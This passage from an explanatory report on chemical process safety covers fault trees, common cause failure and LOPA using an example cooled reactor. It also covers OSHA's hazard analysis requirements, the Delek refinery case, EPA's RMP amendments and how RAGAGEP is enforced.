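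Next, the analyst asks what could immediately cause the top event, then what could immediately cause each of those causes, and so on. Stamatelatos and colleagues advise thinking "myopically". For example, if no water comes out of a tap, the immediate causes are that the tap is blocked or that no water is reaching it. Jumping straight to "the water company has turned off the supply" would skip closer causes, such as a burst pipe in the kitchen.

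Two kinds of logic gate connect an event to its causes, an OR gate when any one cause is enough and an AND gate when all of them must happen. Boeing's *Fault Tree for Safety*, a later guide for aircraft engineers, gives a rule for choosing between them. If an event by itself would cause the one above it, the analyst uses an OR gate. Otherwise, the analyst works out which events are needed together and joins them with an AND gate.

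Under the "no miracles" rule, the analyst may not count on a lucky breakdown to prevent an accident. If the cooling fails, the feed pump might happen to break down at the same time and starve the reaction, but the analyst has to assume that the pump keeps working.

The tree for the reactor, with the shared sensor left out for now, looks like this:

- **The vessel bursts after losing its cooling** (AND gate: all three must happen)
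  - The cooling water stops (OR gate: either is enough)
    - The pump stops
    - The valve sticks shut
  - The trip fails to stop the feed
  - The relief valve fails to open

The analyst stops extending the fault tree where there are good data for the failures, or where more detail would not affect a decision. Stamatelatos and colleagues think analysts go into too much detail more often than too little. A valve may have over a hundred parts, but data on individual parts are scarce, so extra branches mostly add uncertainty.

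### Cut sets and arithmetic

A cut set is a combination of basic failures that is enough to cause the top event. It is a minimal cut set if every failure in it is necessary, so that removing any one would prevent the accident. To find the minimal cut sets, the analyst writes the tree as an equation in which a plus sign means "or" and multiplication means "and". With P for the pump stopping, V for the valve sticking shut, T for the trip failing and R for the relief valve failing:

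top event = (P + V) × T × R = (P × T × R) + (V × T × R)

The reactor therefore has two minimal cut sets, each with three failures. This is useful even without probabilities, because a cut set with only one failure would mean that a single fault could burst the vessel.

Suppose the pump stops 0.1 times a year, or once in ten years, and the valve sticks shut 0.05 times a year, or once in twenty. Suppose also that the trip and the relief valve each fail on 1 in 100 of the occasions when the reactor needs them. These figures are only illustrative. The first two are frequencies and the last two are probabilities, and each cut set must contain exactly one frequency for the answer to come out in accidents per year:

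(0.1 + 0.05) × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.000015 accidents a year

That is about one accident in 67,000 years. Adding the two cut sets slightly overcounts because the pump and the valve could fail together, but the error is negligible when failures are rare.

### The shared sensor and common cause failure

Suppose the shared sensor sticks at a low reading 0.02 times a year, or once in fifty years. That one fault stops the cooling and disables the trip, leaving only the relief valve, so the tree has a new minimal cut set with two failures instead of three.

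| Minimal cut set | Calculation | Accidents a year |
|---|---|---|
| Pump stops, trip fails, relief valve fails | 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.01 | 0.00001 |
| Cooling valve sticks shut, trip fails, relief valve fails | 0.05 × 0.01 × 0.01 | 0.000005 |
| Shared sensor sticks low, relief valve fails | 0.02 × 0.01 | 0.0002 |
| **Total** | | **0.000215** |

The sensor fails less often than the pump or the valve, yet it accounts for 93 percent of the risk. Its cut set alone contributes more than thirteen times the earlier total, and the vessel now bursts about once in 4,700 years.

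This helps a company decide what to fix. The HAZOP worksheet recommended both a standby pump and a separate sensor for the trip. Even a standby pump that never failed would cut the total by less than 5 percent. With separate sensors, an accident that started with the controller's sensor would also require the trip to fail, and the last row would shrink to 0.02 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.000002. The total would fall by more than 90 percent, to 0.000017. Stamatelatos and colleagues report that often only 10 to 20 percent of the basic failures contribute significantly to the top event.

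Careless labelling can easily hide the fact that two branches of a fault tree share a sensor. Suppose one engineer labels the sensor's failure "control sensor fails" in the controller's branch, and another labels it "trip sensor fails" in the trip's branch. The software will treat one sensor as two, multiply the probabilities and underestimate the risk by a factor of about a hundred. Stamatelatos and colleagues therefore insist on agreeing how to name every component before drawing begins.

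Unlike the shared sensor, other shared causes don't appear on the drawings. Two valves may come from the same faulty batch, or a technician may install several non-return valves backwards on the same day. Stamatelatos and colleagues reserve the term "common cause failure" for these hidden links, and illustrate their effect with three identical components, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing. If the failures are independent, the chance of all three failing is 0.001 × 0.001 × 0.001, or one in a billion. If instead 1 percent of failures come from a cause that strikes all three, the chance becomes 0.001 × 0.01, or one in 100,000, which is 10,000 times higher.

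Separate sensors for the reactor would not be fully independent either, since the same technician might calibrate both wrongly. If one sensor failure in ten affected both, the new cut set would add 0.02 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.00002 accidents a year, more than all the others combined. Buying the second sensor from a different manufacturer and having someone else calibrate it would help, but analysts rarely have good data on how much.

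### What a fault tree leaves out

A fault tree covers only one top event, so the reactor's tree has no branch for the storage tank, where liquid flowing backwards could react with no cooling. Even for that one event, it includes only the faults that the analyst thought of and considered realistic. Like a HAZOP, it could not have revealed the second reaction that T2 Laboratories did not know about. A fault tree organises knowledge about how a system fails, and the precision of the final figure can hide gaps in that knowledge.

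Fault trees also represent some events badly. Each event in a basic tree either happens or does not, so a valve that opens halfway is awkward to include. Analysts commonly include skipped steps, but Stamatelatos and colleagues say that analysts generally omit wrong actions people take on their own initiative, because there is no clear limit to what someone might do. If an operator bypassed the trip because it kept shutting down the reactor needlessly, the protection could be lost without the bypass appearing in the tree.

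The failure rates may be wrong for the plant in question. Plants often have an ordinary shut-off valve in the pipe next to a relief valve, so that technicians can remove the relief valve for testing. Bridges and colleagues report that several companies found their relief valves failed on 0.1 to 2 percent of demands, while staff had left the shut-off valve closed 1 to 4 percent of the time, even with a tag showing that it should be open. For this arrangement, the industry's guidebook tells analysts to assume that the relief valve fails 1 time in 10 until the plant can prove otherwise. In the reactor's tree, that change would make every cut set ten times as likely.

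### Layer of protection analysis

Drawing and calculating a full fault tree for every hazard would be very expensive. Layer of protection analysis (LOPA) is a simpler calculation. OSHA's 1992 PSM standard does not name it because it came into wide use only later. A 1993 guide from the Center for Chemical Process Safety (CCPS) suggested an early version, and several companies then developed it separately and compared notes at a conference in Atlanta in 1997. *Layer of Protection Analysis* (2001), the CCPS book that established the method, reports that companies used to decide how many safeguards were enough with subjective arguments and sometimes "simply by the loudness or persistence of an individual".

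Cost was also a motive. Bridges and Dowell, two of the method's originators, recall that some companies wanted a way to resist draft standards that would have required automatic shutdown systems on equipment they already considered safe enough.

LOPA does not find hazards. It starts with a scenario from a HAZOP or what-if review, made up of one cause and one consequence. The analyst then takes these steps:

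1. Estimate how often the cause occurs.
2. List the safeguards that could each stop the accident on their own, called independent protection layers.
3. Estimate the probability that each layer fails when needed.
4. Multiply the frequency by those probabilities.
5. Compare the result with the company's limit for an accident of that severity, and add or improve a layer if the result is too high.

The analyst rounds the figures to the nearest power of ten so that the exponents can be added. For the reactor, the pump stops about once in 10 years (10⁻¹), and the trip and the relief valve each fail about 1 time in 100 (10⁻²). Adding 1 + 2 + 2 gives an accident frequency of 10⁻⁵, or once in 100,000 years. If the company's limit is also 10⁻⁵, the scenario just passes. For a stuck sensor, the analyst cannot count the trip, because it depends on the failed sensor. With only the relief valve counted,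 the frequency is 0.0002 accidents a year, 20 times the limit.

The rule of independence makes the simple multiplication valid. Bridges and colleagues write that if the layers are not independent, analysts need a fault tree or an event tree instead of LOPA. An event tree is a diagram that works forwards from one failure through the success or failure of each safeguard. They have seen organisations break the rule by splitting one shutdown system into two on paper to make the calculated risk smaller. Analysts also break it by accident. Suppose the electric heating on a water pipe in Houston loses power once a year, and the weather is cold enough to freeze the pipe for one week in 52. Multiplying the two gives a frozen pipe about once in 50 years. But freezing weather causes some of the power failures, so the real risk is higher.

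Other errors come from the estimate of harm. When a petrol tank overflowed at the Buncefield fuel depot in England in 2005, the vapour exploded, and the fire engulfed 20 large tanks and burned for five days. Bridges and colleagues write that before then, most analysts would have expected such an overflow to cause a fire inside the wall around the tank. Some analysts also "cook" a result that is too high by multiplying it by the probability that somebody is in the danger zone. Bridges and colleagues write that estimates of this probability below 1 have usually proved wrong in real catastrophes, and that in many cases the people present set off the accident themselves. In one incident at a shift change, the operators, mechanics, foremen and engineers of two shifts were all there trying to solve the problem.

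Practitioners disagree about how often to use LOPA. Bridges and Dowell expected companies to apply it to between 1 and 5 percent of the scenarios from a hazard analysis. Some of their clients insist on applying it to every scenario, often during the HAZOP meetings, which Bridges and Dowell say tires the team and takes time away from finding hazards. The 2001 book, of which they were principal authors, was more favourable to LOPA. It reported that at several companies LOPA had revealed new safety issues in processes that teams had already analysed many times, and had settled disagreements about what to do. Neither work gives any counts, so the evidence on both sides is practitioners' experience.

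One of the 2026 authors concedes that inexperienced teams make more consistent decisions with LOPA than without it. But the paper argues that a company should not trust a team to find hazards if it cannot trust the team to judge them. That is a good argument for training the team, though it does not help a company that has only inexperienced people available now.

### Choosing a method

The methods work best in sequence. A team can use a what-if review while the design is still a sketch, a HAZOP when the drawings are ready, and LOPA for the few scenarios it cannot settle by judgement. It can then reserve fault trees for the most serious accidents, especially where safeguards share parts. The team can also use FMEA for critical machinery, but Stamatelatos and colleagues warn against joining several FMEAs to make a fault tree, because separate lists of single failures do not show how the failures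 combine.

Small plants with standard equipment may need only a checklist and a what-if review, and a HAZOP team there could spend days rediscovering what the codes already require. A checklist alone would be a poor choice for a reactor like the one in the example, since the dangers depend on the particular reaction and on how the controls interact.

| Method | Complexity of the process | Design stage | Information needed |
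|---|---|---|---|
| What-if review | Simple processes, or a first look at a complex one | Any, including the first sketch | A basic description and an experienced team |
| Checklist | Standard equipment that many plants use | Any, once a relevant list exists | An up-to-date list based on codes and past accidents |
| What-if/checklist | Simple to moderate, with some unusual features | Any | An experienced team and a relevant list |
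| HAZOP | Complex processes with many connected pipes and vessels | Nearly final design, or an operating plant | Accurate drawings and operating limits |
| FMEA | Machinery and control equipment where single failures matter | Early enough to change the components, or later for critical equipment | A list of components and how each can fail |
| Fault tree | Complex systems where several safeguards must fail together | Detailed design or operation; earlier with general industry data | A full understanding of the system, and failure rates if the analyst wants a figure |
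| LOPA | Single scenarios with independent safeguards | After another method has found the scenario | Rough failure rates and a limit for tolerable risk |

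## What does the law require of a hazard analysis?

Paragraph (e) of the PSM standard lets the employer choose the method of analysis, but it specifies what the analysis must cover, who must take part and what the employer must do with the findings. Most of the people who commented on OSHA's 1990 proposal addressed this paragraph, and OSHA's 1992 preamble sets out their objections and the agency's replies. The final rule gave companies more flexibility than the proposal on the points they cared about most.

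### The choice of method

The employer must use "one or more" of what-if, checklist, what-if/checklist, HAZOP, FMEA and fault tree analysis, or "an appropriate equivalent methodology", according to the eCFR. The 1990 proposal listed only the six named methods. OSHA considered that list flexible because an employer could pick the one that suited its process. It asked whether to add others, such as those approved by the American Institute of Chemical Engineers, and whether an appendix describing the six methods should be mandatory so that employers would apply them more uniformly.

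Commenters overwhelmingly opposed a closed list of methods. Johnson Wax warned that it would "freeze" hazard analysis at its current stage, and Exxon called the restriction one of its most serious concerns. OSHA had made the same complaint about prescriptive rules in a report on its special inspections. The American Paper Institute wanted no list at all. It argued that which method employers used was unimportant as long as the analysis covered the required matters, and that some employers would need to develop a new method.

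OSHA kept the six named methods and added the open category for unlisted ones. Many commenters suggested limiting the extra methods to those that the Institute of Chemical Engineers recognised, but OSHA declined. An unlisted method qualifies if it can adequately address the matters that paragraph (e) requires every analysis to cover, whether or not other engineers accept it. By contrast, a practice counts as RAGAGEP because engineers generally accept it.

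By that test, LOPA would probably not qualify alone, because it does not find hazards. A company can still use it as a supplement.

OSHA also dropped the appendix describing the methods, reasoning that an open list left it with no purpose. The standard therefore names HAZOP without defining it, and employers have to consult guidebooks or IEC 61882 to learn what a proper HAZOP involves. The main legal protection against a bad choice of method is a requirement OSHA added to the final rule that the analysis be "appropriate to the complexity of the process". A bare checklist for the cooled reactor would be hard to defend under that requirement.

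The Synthetic Organic Chemical Manufacturers Association, the trade body for companies that make chemicals in batches, said that some plants changed their equipment layout every week and that each new order might require a new analysis. It asked OSHA to let companies analyse one representative batch in place of many similar ones. OSHA agreed and put guidance on this in Appendix C, the standard's compliance guidelines.

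### What every analysis must address

Whatever the method, the analysis must address seven matters. The right-hand column applies them to the reactor from the HAZOP example.

| Matter | Origin | In the cooled reactor |
|---|---|---|
| Hazards of the process | 1990 proposal | The runaway reaction |
| Previous incidents with a likely potential for catastrophe | OSHA added it to match the Clean Air Act Amendments | An earlier loss of cooling, even a harmless one |
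| Engineering and administrative controls, and how they interrelate | 1990 proposal; API suggested mentioning leak detection | The controller and the trip share a sensor |
| Consequences if those controls fail | 1990 proposal | The feed continues after the trip should have stopped it |
| Facility siting | OSHA added it after testimony at the hearings | A control room within reach of a blast |
| Human factors | OSHA added it | An operator enters too high a feed rate |
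| A qualitative evaluation of the range of possible effects on employees | OSHA reworded the proposal | How many people a burst vessel might injure, and how badly |

The harmless cooling failures that preceded the Monsanto explosion show why a hazard analysis must cover previous incidents. They also show that this requirement only helps if someone on the team recognises that a harmless event could have been a catastrophe.

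The last matter caused the most trouble. The proposal would have required "a consequence analysis", and companies feared that inspectors would take this to mean probabilities and computer models of vapour clouds. Mobil's research company argued that such calculations rest on subjective assumptions and are hard to validate, and that the country had no accepted risk criteria for industrial processes to compare the results with. OSHA replied that it had never intended to require probabilistic risk assessment, and that the evidence before it was too thin to establish what a reasonable quantitative analysis would be. The final text therefore requires a "qualitative evaluation", so an employer may use a fault tree without quantifying it.

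### The team

The team must have expertise in engineering and in process operations, and at least one member must be an employee with experience in the process being analyzed. A small firm can hire consultants for the rest. Someone on the team must also know the analysis method, a requirement OSHA added after numerous commenters pointed out that the proposed rule lacked it.

OSHA also asked whether every team should include an employee representative, which in many plants would mean a union member. The Clean Air Act Amendments required employers to "consult" employees and their representatives on hazard assessments. Exxon interpreted this as an exchange of views before the analysis began, while the United Steelworkers interpreted it as a place on the team, though without a veto. OSHA decided not to require a representative on the team and instead put the duty to consult in the separate element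 on employee participation.

The paragraph sets no minimum team size. It also does not require the team leader to be independent of the design, although the New South Wales Department of Planning recommends this.

### Findings, deadlines and records

OSHA's proposal would have required employers to implement the team's recommendations. The Fertilizer Institute objected that a team has no time to research every idea fully and should be free to make broad recommendations "at risk of being wrong". The batch manufacturers added that further study often produces a better solution than the team's. OSHA agreed and instead required employers to see that recommendations are "resolved" in a timely manner.

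An employer must write down why it rejects or modifies a recommendation. If it decides to act, it must write a schedule, finish the work as soon as possible and tell the affected workers. OSHA expected most actions to take one to two years. At new facilities, however, the employer must resolve or implement the recommendations before startup.

The change was sensible because a hazard analysis depends on people speaking up, and managers would have a reason to discourage suggestions if every one became a legal obligation. But "resolved" is much vaguer than "implemented", and OSHA later lost a case because of that vagueness.

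The proposal had no deadline for the first round of analyses. Commenters suggested deadlines ranging from immediate completion to ten years, and API asked for seven because it thought too few experienced people were available to lead the studies. OSHA allowed five years, with the first quarter of the analyses due after two, to leave time for compiling process safety information. Employers also had to document their reasons for the order of the analyses, considering the extent of the hazards, the number of employees at risk, and the age and operating history of each process. An analysis completed after May 1987 counted as an initial analysis if it met the paragraph's requirements.

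Every five years, a qualified team must update and "revalidate" each analysis so that it matches the current process. Pennzoil and API supported the interval on the understanding that the team would not always have to start again. It would review the old analysis, look at what had changed and decide how much to redo. OSHA said it agreed with these commenters, which gives some support to shorter exercises such as the IChemE Safety Centre's Delta HAZOP.

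OSHA had proposed that employers keep only the two most recent analyses. The final rule requires them to keep every analysis, revalidation and documented resolution for the life of the process.

### What an inspector can check

Paragraph (e) contains no numerical limit on risk and no test of quality beyond words such as "appropriate". The employer does not need OSHA's approval for the analysis, which stays in the company's files until an inspector asks for it.

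An inspector can then check the file against the rule. The dates show whether the employer revalidated on time, and the list of participants shows whether anyone knew the process and the method. The worksheets show whether the team considered siting or human factors, and the action log shows which recommendations are still open. OSHA has drafted standard wording for some citations, including one for failing to consult employees on the analysis.

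Bad judgement is much harder to cite. Suppose the reactor team notices the shared sensor, writes that it is very unlikely to stick, and recommends nothing. Even if an inspector thinks this is badly wrong, the government can win a contested case only by proving that the standard applied, that the employer failed to comply with it, that employees had access to the dangerous condition, and that the employer knew of the condition or could have known with reasonable diligence. Failure to comply is the hard part to prove, because the standard's hazard analysis paragraph doesn't require an estimate of likelihood, let alone a correct one. If the team had missed the shared sensor altogether, the inspector could at least argue that the team had failed to address how the controls interrelate. The dispute over BP-Husky's refinery included an omitted hazard of this sort.

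Checking the records of a hazard analysis also takes expertise. OSHA's *29 CFR 1910.119, Process Safety Management of Highly Hazardous Chemicals* (1994), the agency's instruction to its inspectors, let less specialised staff examine subjects such as training, contractors and hot work permits, but not hazard analyses. Leaders of the full inspections needed to have worked in the chemical industry and taken a course in hazard analysis. OSHA expected to do only a limited number of these inspections each year, and at first asked each region to nominate five candidate plants.

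A new directive replaced that instruction in January 2024. It dropped the inspection checklist in favour of questions and answers, according to *OSHA Updates Enforcement Document for Process Safety Management Standard* (2024), a notice from AIHA, a professional association for occupational hygienists. The directive explains how OSHA interprets the standard but does not have the force of a rule.

### The Delek refinery

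Unresolved recommendations should be among the easiest violations to prove, because the employer's own records list them. OSHA proved that a refinery in Tyler, Texas, had left recommendations unresolved, but it lost the case.

Delek Refining bought the plant from Crown Central in April 2005. In December 2007 it hired its first process safety coordinator, who at first understood that all of Crown's recommendations were complete, then found that they were not. The old analyses were in several places on the site. A consultancy spent weeks listing which recommendations were open and which were closed, and the coordinator gave the list to OSHA's inspectors on 11 March 2008, about three weeks after they arrived. The lead inspector asked one manager about items listed as having been closed a day or two after the inspection began, and fewer than half of them had actually been closed.

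Administrative law judge Dennis Phillips, in *Secretary of Labor v. Delek Refining, Ltd* (2011), went through the list item by item. He excluded the recommendations from the refinery's property insurer, and two more because the evidence did not show that they involved a hazard. That left 16 open recommendations out of 101 on the list. Five had high priority. One, made in 1994 and still open in November 2009, was for a remotely operated valve on a reactor because of the danger of fire. Another from 1994 was to label the pipes, and a worker had since grabbed a steam line and burned himself.

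Delek argued that it had relied on Crown's assurances and had spent millions on improvements that did more for safety. The judge did not accept that a buyer could leave the old analyses unread for nearly three years. The refinery's manager had admitted, "We knew that there were PHA items that were outstanding". The penalty was $6,300.

In 2015 the Occupational Safety and Health Review Commission upheld the citation in *Secretary of Labor v. Delek Refining, Ltd* by two votes to one. The majority held that the standard attaches to the process, so the duty to deal with old findings continues after a sale. It also rejected Delek's argument that OSHA had acted too late. The Occupational Safety and Health Act bars citations more than six months after the "occurrence" of a violation, but the majority reasoned that the violation continued every day because the dangers persisted for as long as nobody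 dealt with the recommendations.

The Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Texas, disagreed in December 2016. Judge Elrod (2016), in *Delek Refining, Limited v. Occupational Safety and Health Review Commission*, wrote that the violation occurred once, when the employer failed to act in time, and that the six months ran from then. She followed a 2012 decision by another appeals court about a company that had not recorded injuries. The Commission had distinguished that case, reasoning that paragraph (e) requires corrective action as well as paperwork. But the government had conceded that an employer may justifiably decline a recommendation. The court concluded that the paragraph does not require anyone to fix the hazard, so it differed from the kind of safety rule that an employer might violate continuously. The agency lost partly because the wording had been changed from "implemented"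 to "resolved".

The reasoning rests on the words "address" and "resolved", but leaves out the duty to "complete actions as soon as possible" once the employer has decided to act. At least one of the open items seems to fall under that duty. Delek had ordered an emergency isolation valve for a planned shutdown in 2005, but the valve arrived too late, and the refinery did not install it until 2009.

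In practice, OSHA has only a short time to cite an employer for failing to act on a recommendation. Suppose a team makes a recommendation in January 2027 and two years is the longest delay that counts as timely, a question the court left undecided. The violation then occurs in January 2029, and OSHA has until July 2029 to issue a citation. After that, it can no longer cite the employer for the delay, even if the employer still hasn't acted.

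Elrod left open whether continuing, unlawful risks to employees might extend the limit in other cases. She also left intact the "discovery rule", which lets OSHA cite an uncorrected violation within six months of when it learned of the facts or should have. The government had not relied on that rule, though it might have helped, since OSHA received the list in March 2008 and issued the citation in August, just over five months later. The court did not rule on whether a buyer inherits the seller's unfinished recommendations.

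### EPA's version of the paragraph

The RMP rule's hazard analysis section, 40 CFR 68.67, copies most of OSHA's paragraph (e) almost word for word, including the open category of methods, the team requirement, the duty to resolve findings and the five-year cycle. An analysis that satisfies OSHA's paragraph also counts as the initial analysis under EPA's rule. The main difference in EPA's original text is that it does not limit the effects of an accident to those on employees in the workplace.

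Amendments in March 2024 widened the gap. The amended text, which the compliance publisher J. J. Keller (2024) reproduces, adds natural hazards to the list of matters and extends siting to dangers from neighbouring plants. Refineries and chemical manufacturers must also consider safer alternatives in a fixed order of preference. Inherently safer design, such as using a less dangerous chemical, comes first. Next come passive measures, which work without anyone or anything having to act, then active devices such as the reactor's trip, and finally procedures.

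Some of these plants must also put at least one measure in place: those within a mile of another such plant, those that have had a reportable accident since their last analysis, and refineries that use hydrofluoric acid in the alkylation process. They must start with a passive measure or something at least as effective, and may move down the order only if the better options are impracticable. The company must document that impracticability to the agency's satisfaction, and higher costs or lower profits alone do not establish it. OSHA's paragraph has no comparable requirement, because it lets the employer turn down any recommendation for a good written reason.

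Another amendment requires the hazard analysis team to address any gaps in safety between the engineering codes the process was built to and the most current versions of those codes. OSHA's paragraph (e) does not mention codes, which the PSM standard covers elsewhere.

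## What is RAGAGEP, and how does it serve as a yardstick?

Paragraph (d)(3)(ii) of the PSM standard, on process safety information, requires employers to document that equipment complies with "recognized and generally accepted good engineering practices" (RAGAGEP). Paragraph (j)(4)(ii), on mechanical integrity, requires inspection and testing procedures to follow the same practices. The rule does not define the phrase or list the codes that would satisfy it.

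Paragraph (j)(4)(iii), on how often employers inspect and test, uses the shorter phrase "good engineering practices". OSHA apparently meant to use the full phrase here too. It announced that decision in the preamble to the final rule, *Process Safety Management of Highly Hazardous Chemicals; Explosives and Blasting Agents*, but the published text omits the words "recognized and generally accepted". OSHA now interprets the provision as referring to RAGAGEP anyway.

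The phrase does not appear in paragraph (e), so it does not affect the choice of hazard analysis method. In the cooled reactor, paragraph (e) covers the choice between a HAZOP and a checklist, and whether the team looked at the shared sensor. RAGAGEP applies to whether the relief valve is big enough, correctly installed and tested often enough. OSHA told its inspectors in 2015 that published practices can still help them recognise a hazard when they review other parts of a company's programme.

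### How the phrase got into the rule

OSHA's 1990 proposal relied much more on published codes. It would have required equipment to comply with applicable consensus codes and standards where they existed, or otherwise to be consistent with "recognized and generally accepted engineering practices". Inspections and tests would also have had to follow applicable codes and standards, and the proposal gave examples of them.

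Many companies objected, some because they feared that OSHA would turn every relevant code into binding law. Mars, the food company, complained of "an attempt to incorporate by reference" everything issued by four standards bodies, including the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) and the National Fire Protection Association (NFPA). Others pointed out that employers would have to obtain all these documents, some of which conflicted with each other, and guess which ones OSHA had in mind.

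Arco Chemical argued that some standards were outdated and no longer represented a consensus on good practice. It added that a published standard is often only the "least common denominator" a committee could agree on, so a company with stricter internal rules should be able to use those instead. Union Carbide also wanted to be able to use internal standards, and the American Iron and Steel Institute suggested adding "recognized and generally accepted engineering practice" to the inspection paragraph.

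OSHA replied that it had meant the codes only as examples and had never intended to incorporate them all. It dropped the list of standards bodies and adopted the commenters' phrase, which it thought would cover a facility's "appropriate internal standards" as well as published codes.

Industry therefore got the flexible wording it had asked for, but that wording requires a practice to be good as well as generally accepted. OSHA has used this requirement in the past to conclude that particular provisions in published guidance were not RAGAGEP because they gave too little protection.

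### Why not a fixed edition?

The usual alternative is incorporation by reference. A regulation names a specific edition of a document, and that edition binds everyone as if the agency had printed it in the rule. If the committee that wrote the document later revises it, the revision has no legal force until the agency amends the regulation.

With a fixed edition, employers know what to buy and read, inspectors can compare the equipment with the text, and judges do not have to decide what engineers generally accept. But the edition goes out of date. OSHA has not updated the PSM standard since 1992, so if it had written that year's editions into the rule, they would still be the law today, whatever engineers had learned since.

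EPA's RMP rule used to let plants in the middle of its three tiers show that their designs were safe by complying with federal or state regulations for their industry. EPA deleted that provision in 2024 because such regulations sometimes lag behind current RAGAGEP and protect people less well. The agency's 2026 proposal would undo much of the 2024 rule but keep this deletion.

Because the phrase is open-ended, employers must find out which practices apply to them. EPA acknowledges that a complex plant may use hundreds of codes and standards, and that it has no complete list of them. Its form for middle-tier plants has checkboxes for a few familiar codes, such as NFPA 58 for propane, and a box marked "Other". EPA collects no information on codes from top-tier plants, which face the most demanding rules, but in 2026 it asked for comments on whether to start.

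### Where the practices come from

OSHA's current view of RAGAGEP is in a memorandum to its regional administrators dated 11 May 2016, OSHA's *RAGAGEP in Process Safety Management Enforcement* (2016). It describes four kinds of source:

- **Widely adopted codes.** Governments have written these into their own laws. Many state and municipal building codes adopt NFPA 70, the National Electrical Code, for example.
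- **Consensus documents.** Organisations such as ASME write these under procedures set by the American National Standards Institute (ANSI), and must show that their committees are diverse and broadly representative. ASME's B31.3 code for process piping is one.
- **Non-consensus documents.** An industry body writes these without following ANSI's procedures. The Chlorine Institute's pamphlets on handling chlorine are an example. OSHA also regards manufacturers' recommendations as a potential source.
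- **Internal standards.** A company writes these for its own plants.

These sources are not listed in order of rank, and the employer chooses among them. OSHA will accept a widely adopted code, a consensus document or a widely adopted non-consensus document as RAGAGEP "where applicable and appropriate". For example, OSHA recognises both an API recommended practice and an international standard for installing relief valves. Their requirements are similar but not identical, and an employer may use either.

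Inspectors examine a company's internal standards more closely to assess whether they represent generally accepted good practice, since writing a practice down does not make it so. OSHA lists several legitimate reasons for having internal standards. A company may need to turn a general code into detailed procedures for its own staff, may own unusual equipment that no published code covers, or may want to control a hazard more effectively than the code does.

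OSHA limits the employer's choice in other ways. The code has to fit the equipment, and OSHA warns that some employers have applied inspection practices for ammonia refrigeration vessels in chemical plants and refineries. Picking individual provisions from several codes may also be a mistake, since committees design each code's requirements to work together. A company that picks the lenient provisions from each could end up with less protection than any single code would give. If the chosen code leaves some hazards uncontrolled, OSHA expects the employer to add other practices to control them.

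OSHA can also cite a company for breaking its own rules when they are stricter than published practice. Suppose the published practice for the reactor's relief valve allows a test every two years, but the company's written procedure requires one every year. If the company tests every two years, it meets the published practice, but an inspector could still consider a citation for not following its own inspection procedures. This is reasonable where the company had a safety reason for the stricter rule, but it may also lead cautious lawyers to advise companies against writing stricter rules.

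The Review Commission has ruled on how much the employer's choice counts for, in its decision on BP-Husky's refinery.

### "Shall", "should" and "such as"

Codes use "shall" for minimum requirements and "should" for recommendations. OSHA's 2016 memorandum sets a different enforcement policy for each.

Suppose the company with the reactor adopts a standard on relief valves. Under the standard, the pipe leading to the valve *shall* be at least as wide as the valve's inlet and *should* have no bends. An inspector finds that the pipe is too narrow and has two bends.

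OSHA presumes that the narrow pipe is a violation, but the company can explain why it departed from the standard and why it believes its approach still reflects RAGAGEP. OSHA makes no presumption about the bends. The inspector has to evaluate whether the layout reflects good practice despite them, and whether the company has documented that its equipment complies with RAGAGEP. The company does not have to write down why it didn't follow the recommendation. If the pipe had been straight, OSHA would have presumed that the layout was acceptable.

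Under the same policy, "shall not" works like "shall", and a company is not presumed to be in violation for doing something that falls under "should not" wording in its chosen code.

Some parts of a code fit this scheme poorly or not at all. Many codes have appendices, which may be "normative", meaning they explain how to comply, or "informative", meaning they give background. OSHA thinks employers should read informative appendices because they may identify hazards, but it does not expect employers to track down every source cited in them.

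These presumptions guide inspectors but do not bind judges. OSHA states at the top of the memorandum that such documents explain existing requirements and "cannot create additional employer obligations". In a contested case, the government must still prove that the employer failed to comply.

An inspector who finds the narrow pipe can cite the company under paragraph (d)(3)(ii) on either of two grounds. The company may have failed to document that the equipment complies with RAGAGEP, or the equipment may not comply, in which case no accurate document could show that it does. In both cases, OSHA instructs inspectors to cite the failure to document compliance, describe the hazard, such as exposure to a fire or an explosion, and name the practice that the employer selected.

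If the employer has not selected a RAGAGEP, the inspector writes that the employer failed to document compliance with RAGAGEP "such as" a particular code. The citation is worded this way because the rule does not make any one code compulsory. The code serves as evidence of good practice, and the employer can still show that it followed another good practice. The code cited must be relevant, and OSHA admits that its inspectors have sometimes got this wrong. In ammonia refrigeration cases, some cited API's documents on relief valves, which did not apply.

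RAGAGEP also helps determine when an employer must repair equipment. Under the mechanical integrity element, equipment is deficient if it is outside the acceptable limits in the process safety information, which includes RAGAGEP. OSHA had proposed that employers correct every deficiency before using the equipment again. Amoco and others replied that this would force sudden shutdowns, which are dangerous in themselves. The final rule therefore allows an employer to keep using the equipment while it arranges a timely repair, if it takes the measures needed to operate safely in the meantime.

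### The memorandum that OSHA withdrew

The 2016 memorandum replaced a stricter one from eleven months earlier, OSHA's *RAGAGEP in Process Safety Management Enforcement* (2015). OSHA described the replacement as a clarification without "any substantive change in OSHA enforcement policy", but comparing the two texts makes that hard to accept.

| Situation | June 2015 | May 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| The employer uses an internal standard | It must meet or exceed the protection in published practices, where these exist | It must represent RAGAGEP, and no kind of source ranks above another |
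| The employer misses a "shall" | OSHA presumes a violation | OSHA presumes a violation, but the employer may explain its reasons |
| The employer departs from a "should" | The inspector checks whether the alternative is at least as protective, or whether the recommendation does not apply | OSHA presumes no violation, and the employer need not document the departure |
| The employer does what a code says it "should not" | OSHA presumes a violation | OSHA presumes no violation |
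| A committee tightens a code without applying it to existing equipment | The employer need not upgrade, but must address the issues that the update raises | The employer need not upgrade, but must document that its equipment is safe |

The 2015 version also described RAGAGEP as applying to installation and operation as well as to design and maintenance, and it extended the duty to document compliance to any equipment that could affect a covered process.

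Three trade associations sued in the federal appeals court in Washington: the American Fuel & Petrochemical Manufacturers (AFPM), the American Petroleum Institute and the American Chemistry Council. They argued that the memorandum unlawfully expanded the requirements and, according to AFPM (2016), would undermine the industry's own safety efforts. They agreed to drop the case in return for the revision.

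Part of the complaint was procedural. An agency normally has to publish a proposed rule and consider comments before it imposes new duties. The law firm Keller and Heckman objected that OSHA had issued three memoranda on the PSM standard in June 2015 without giving companies notice, a chance to comment or time to adjust. It also complained that one of them would require measures that OSHA had proposed and then abandoned in the original rulemaking.

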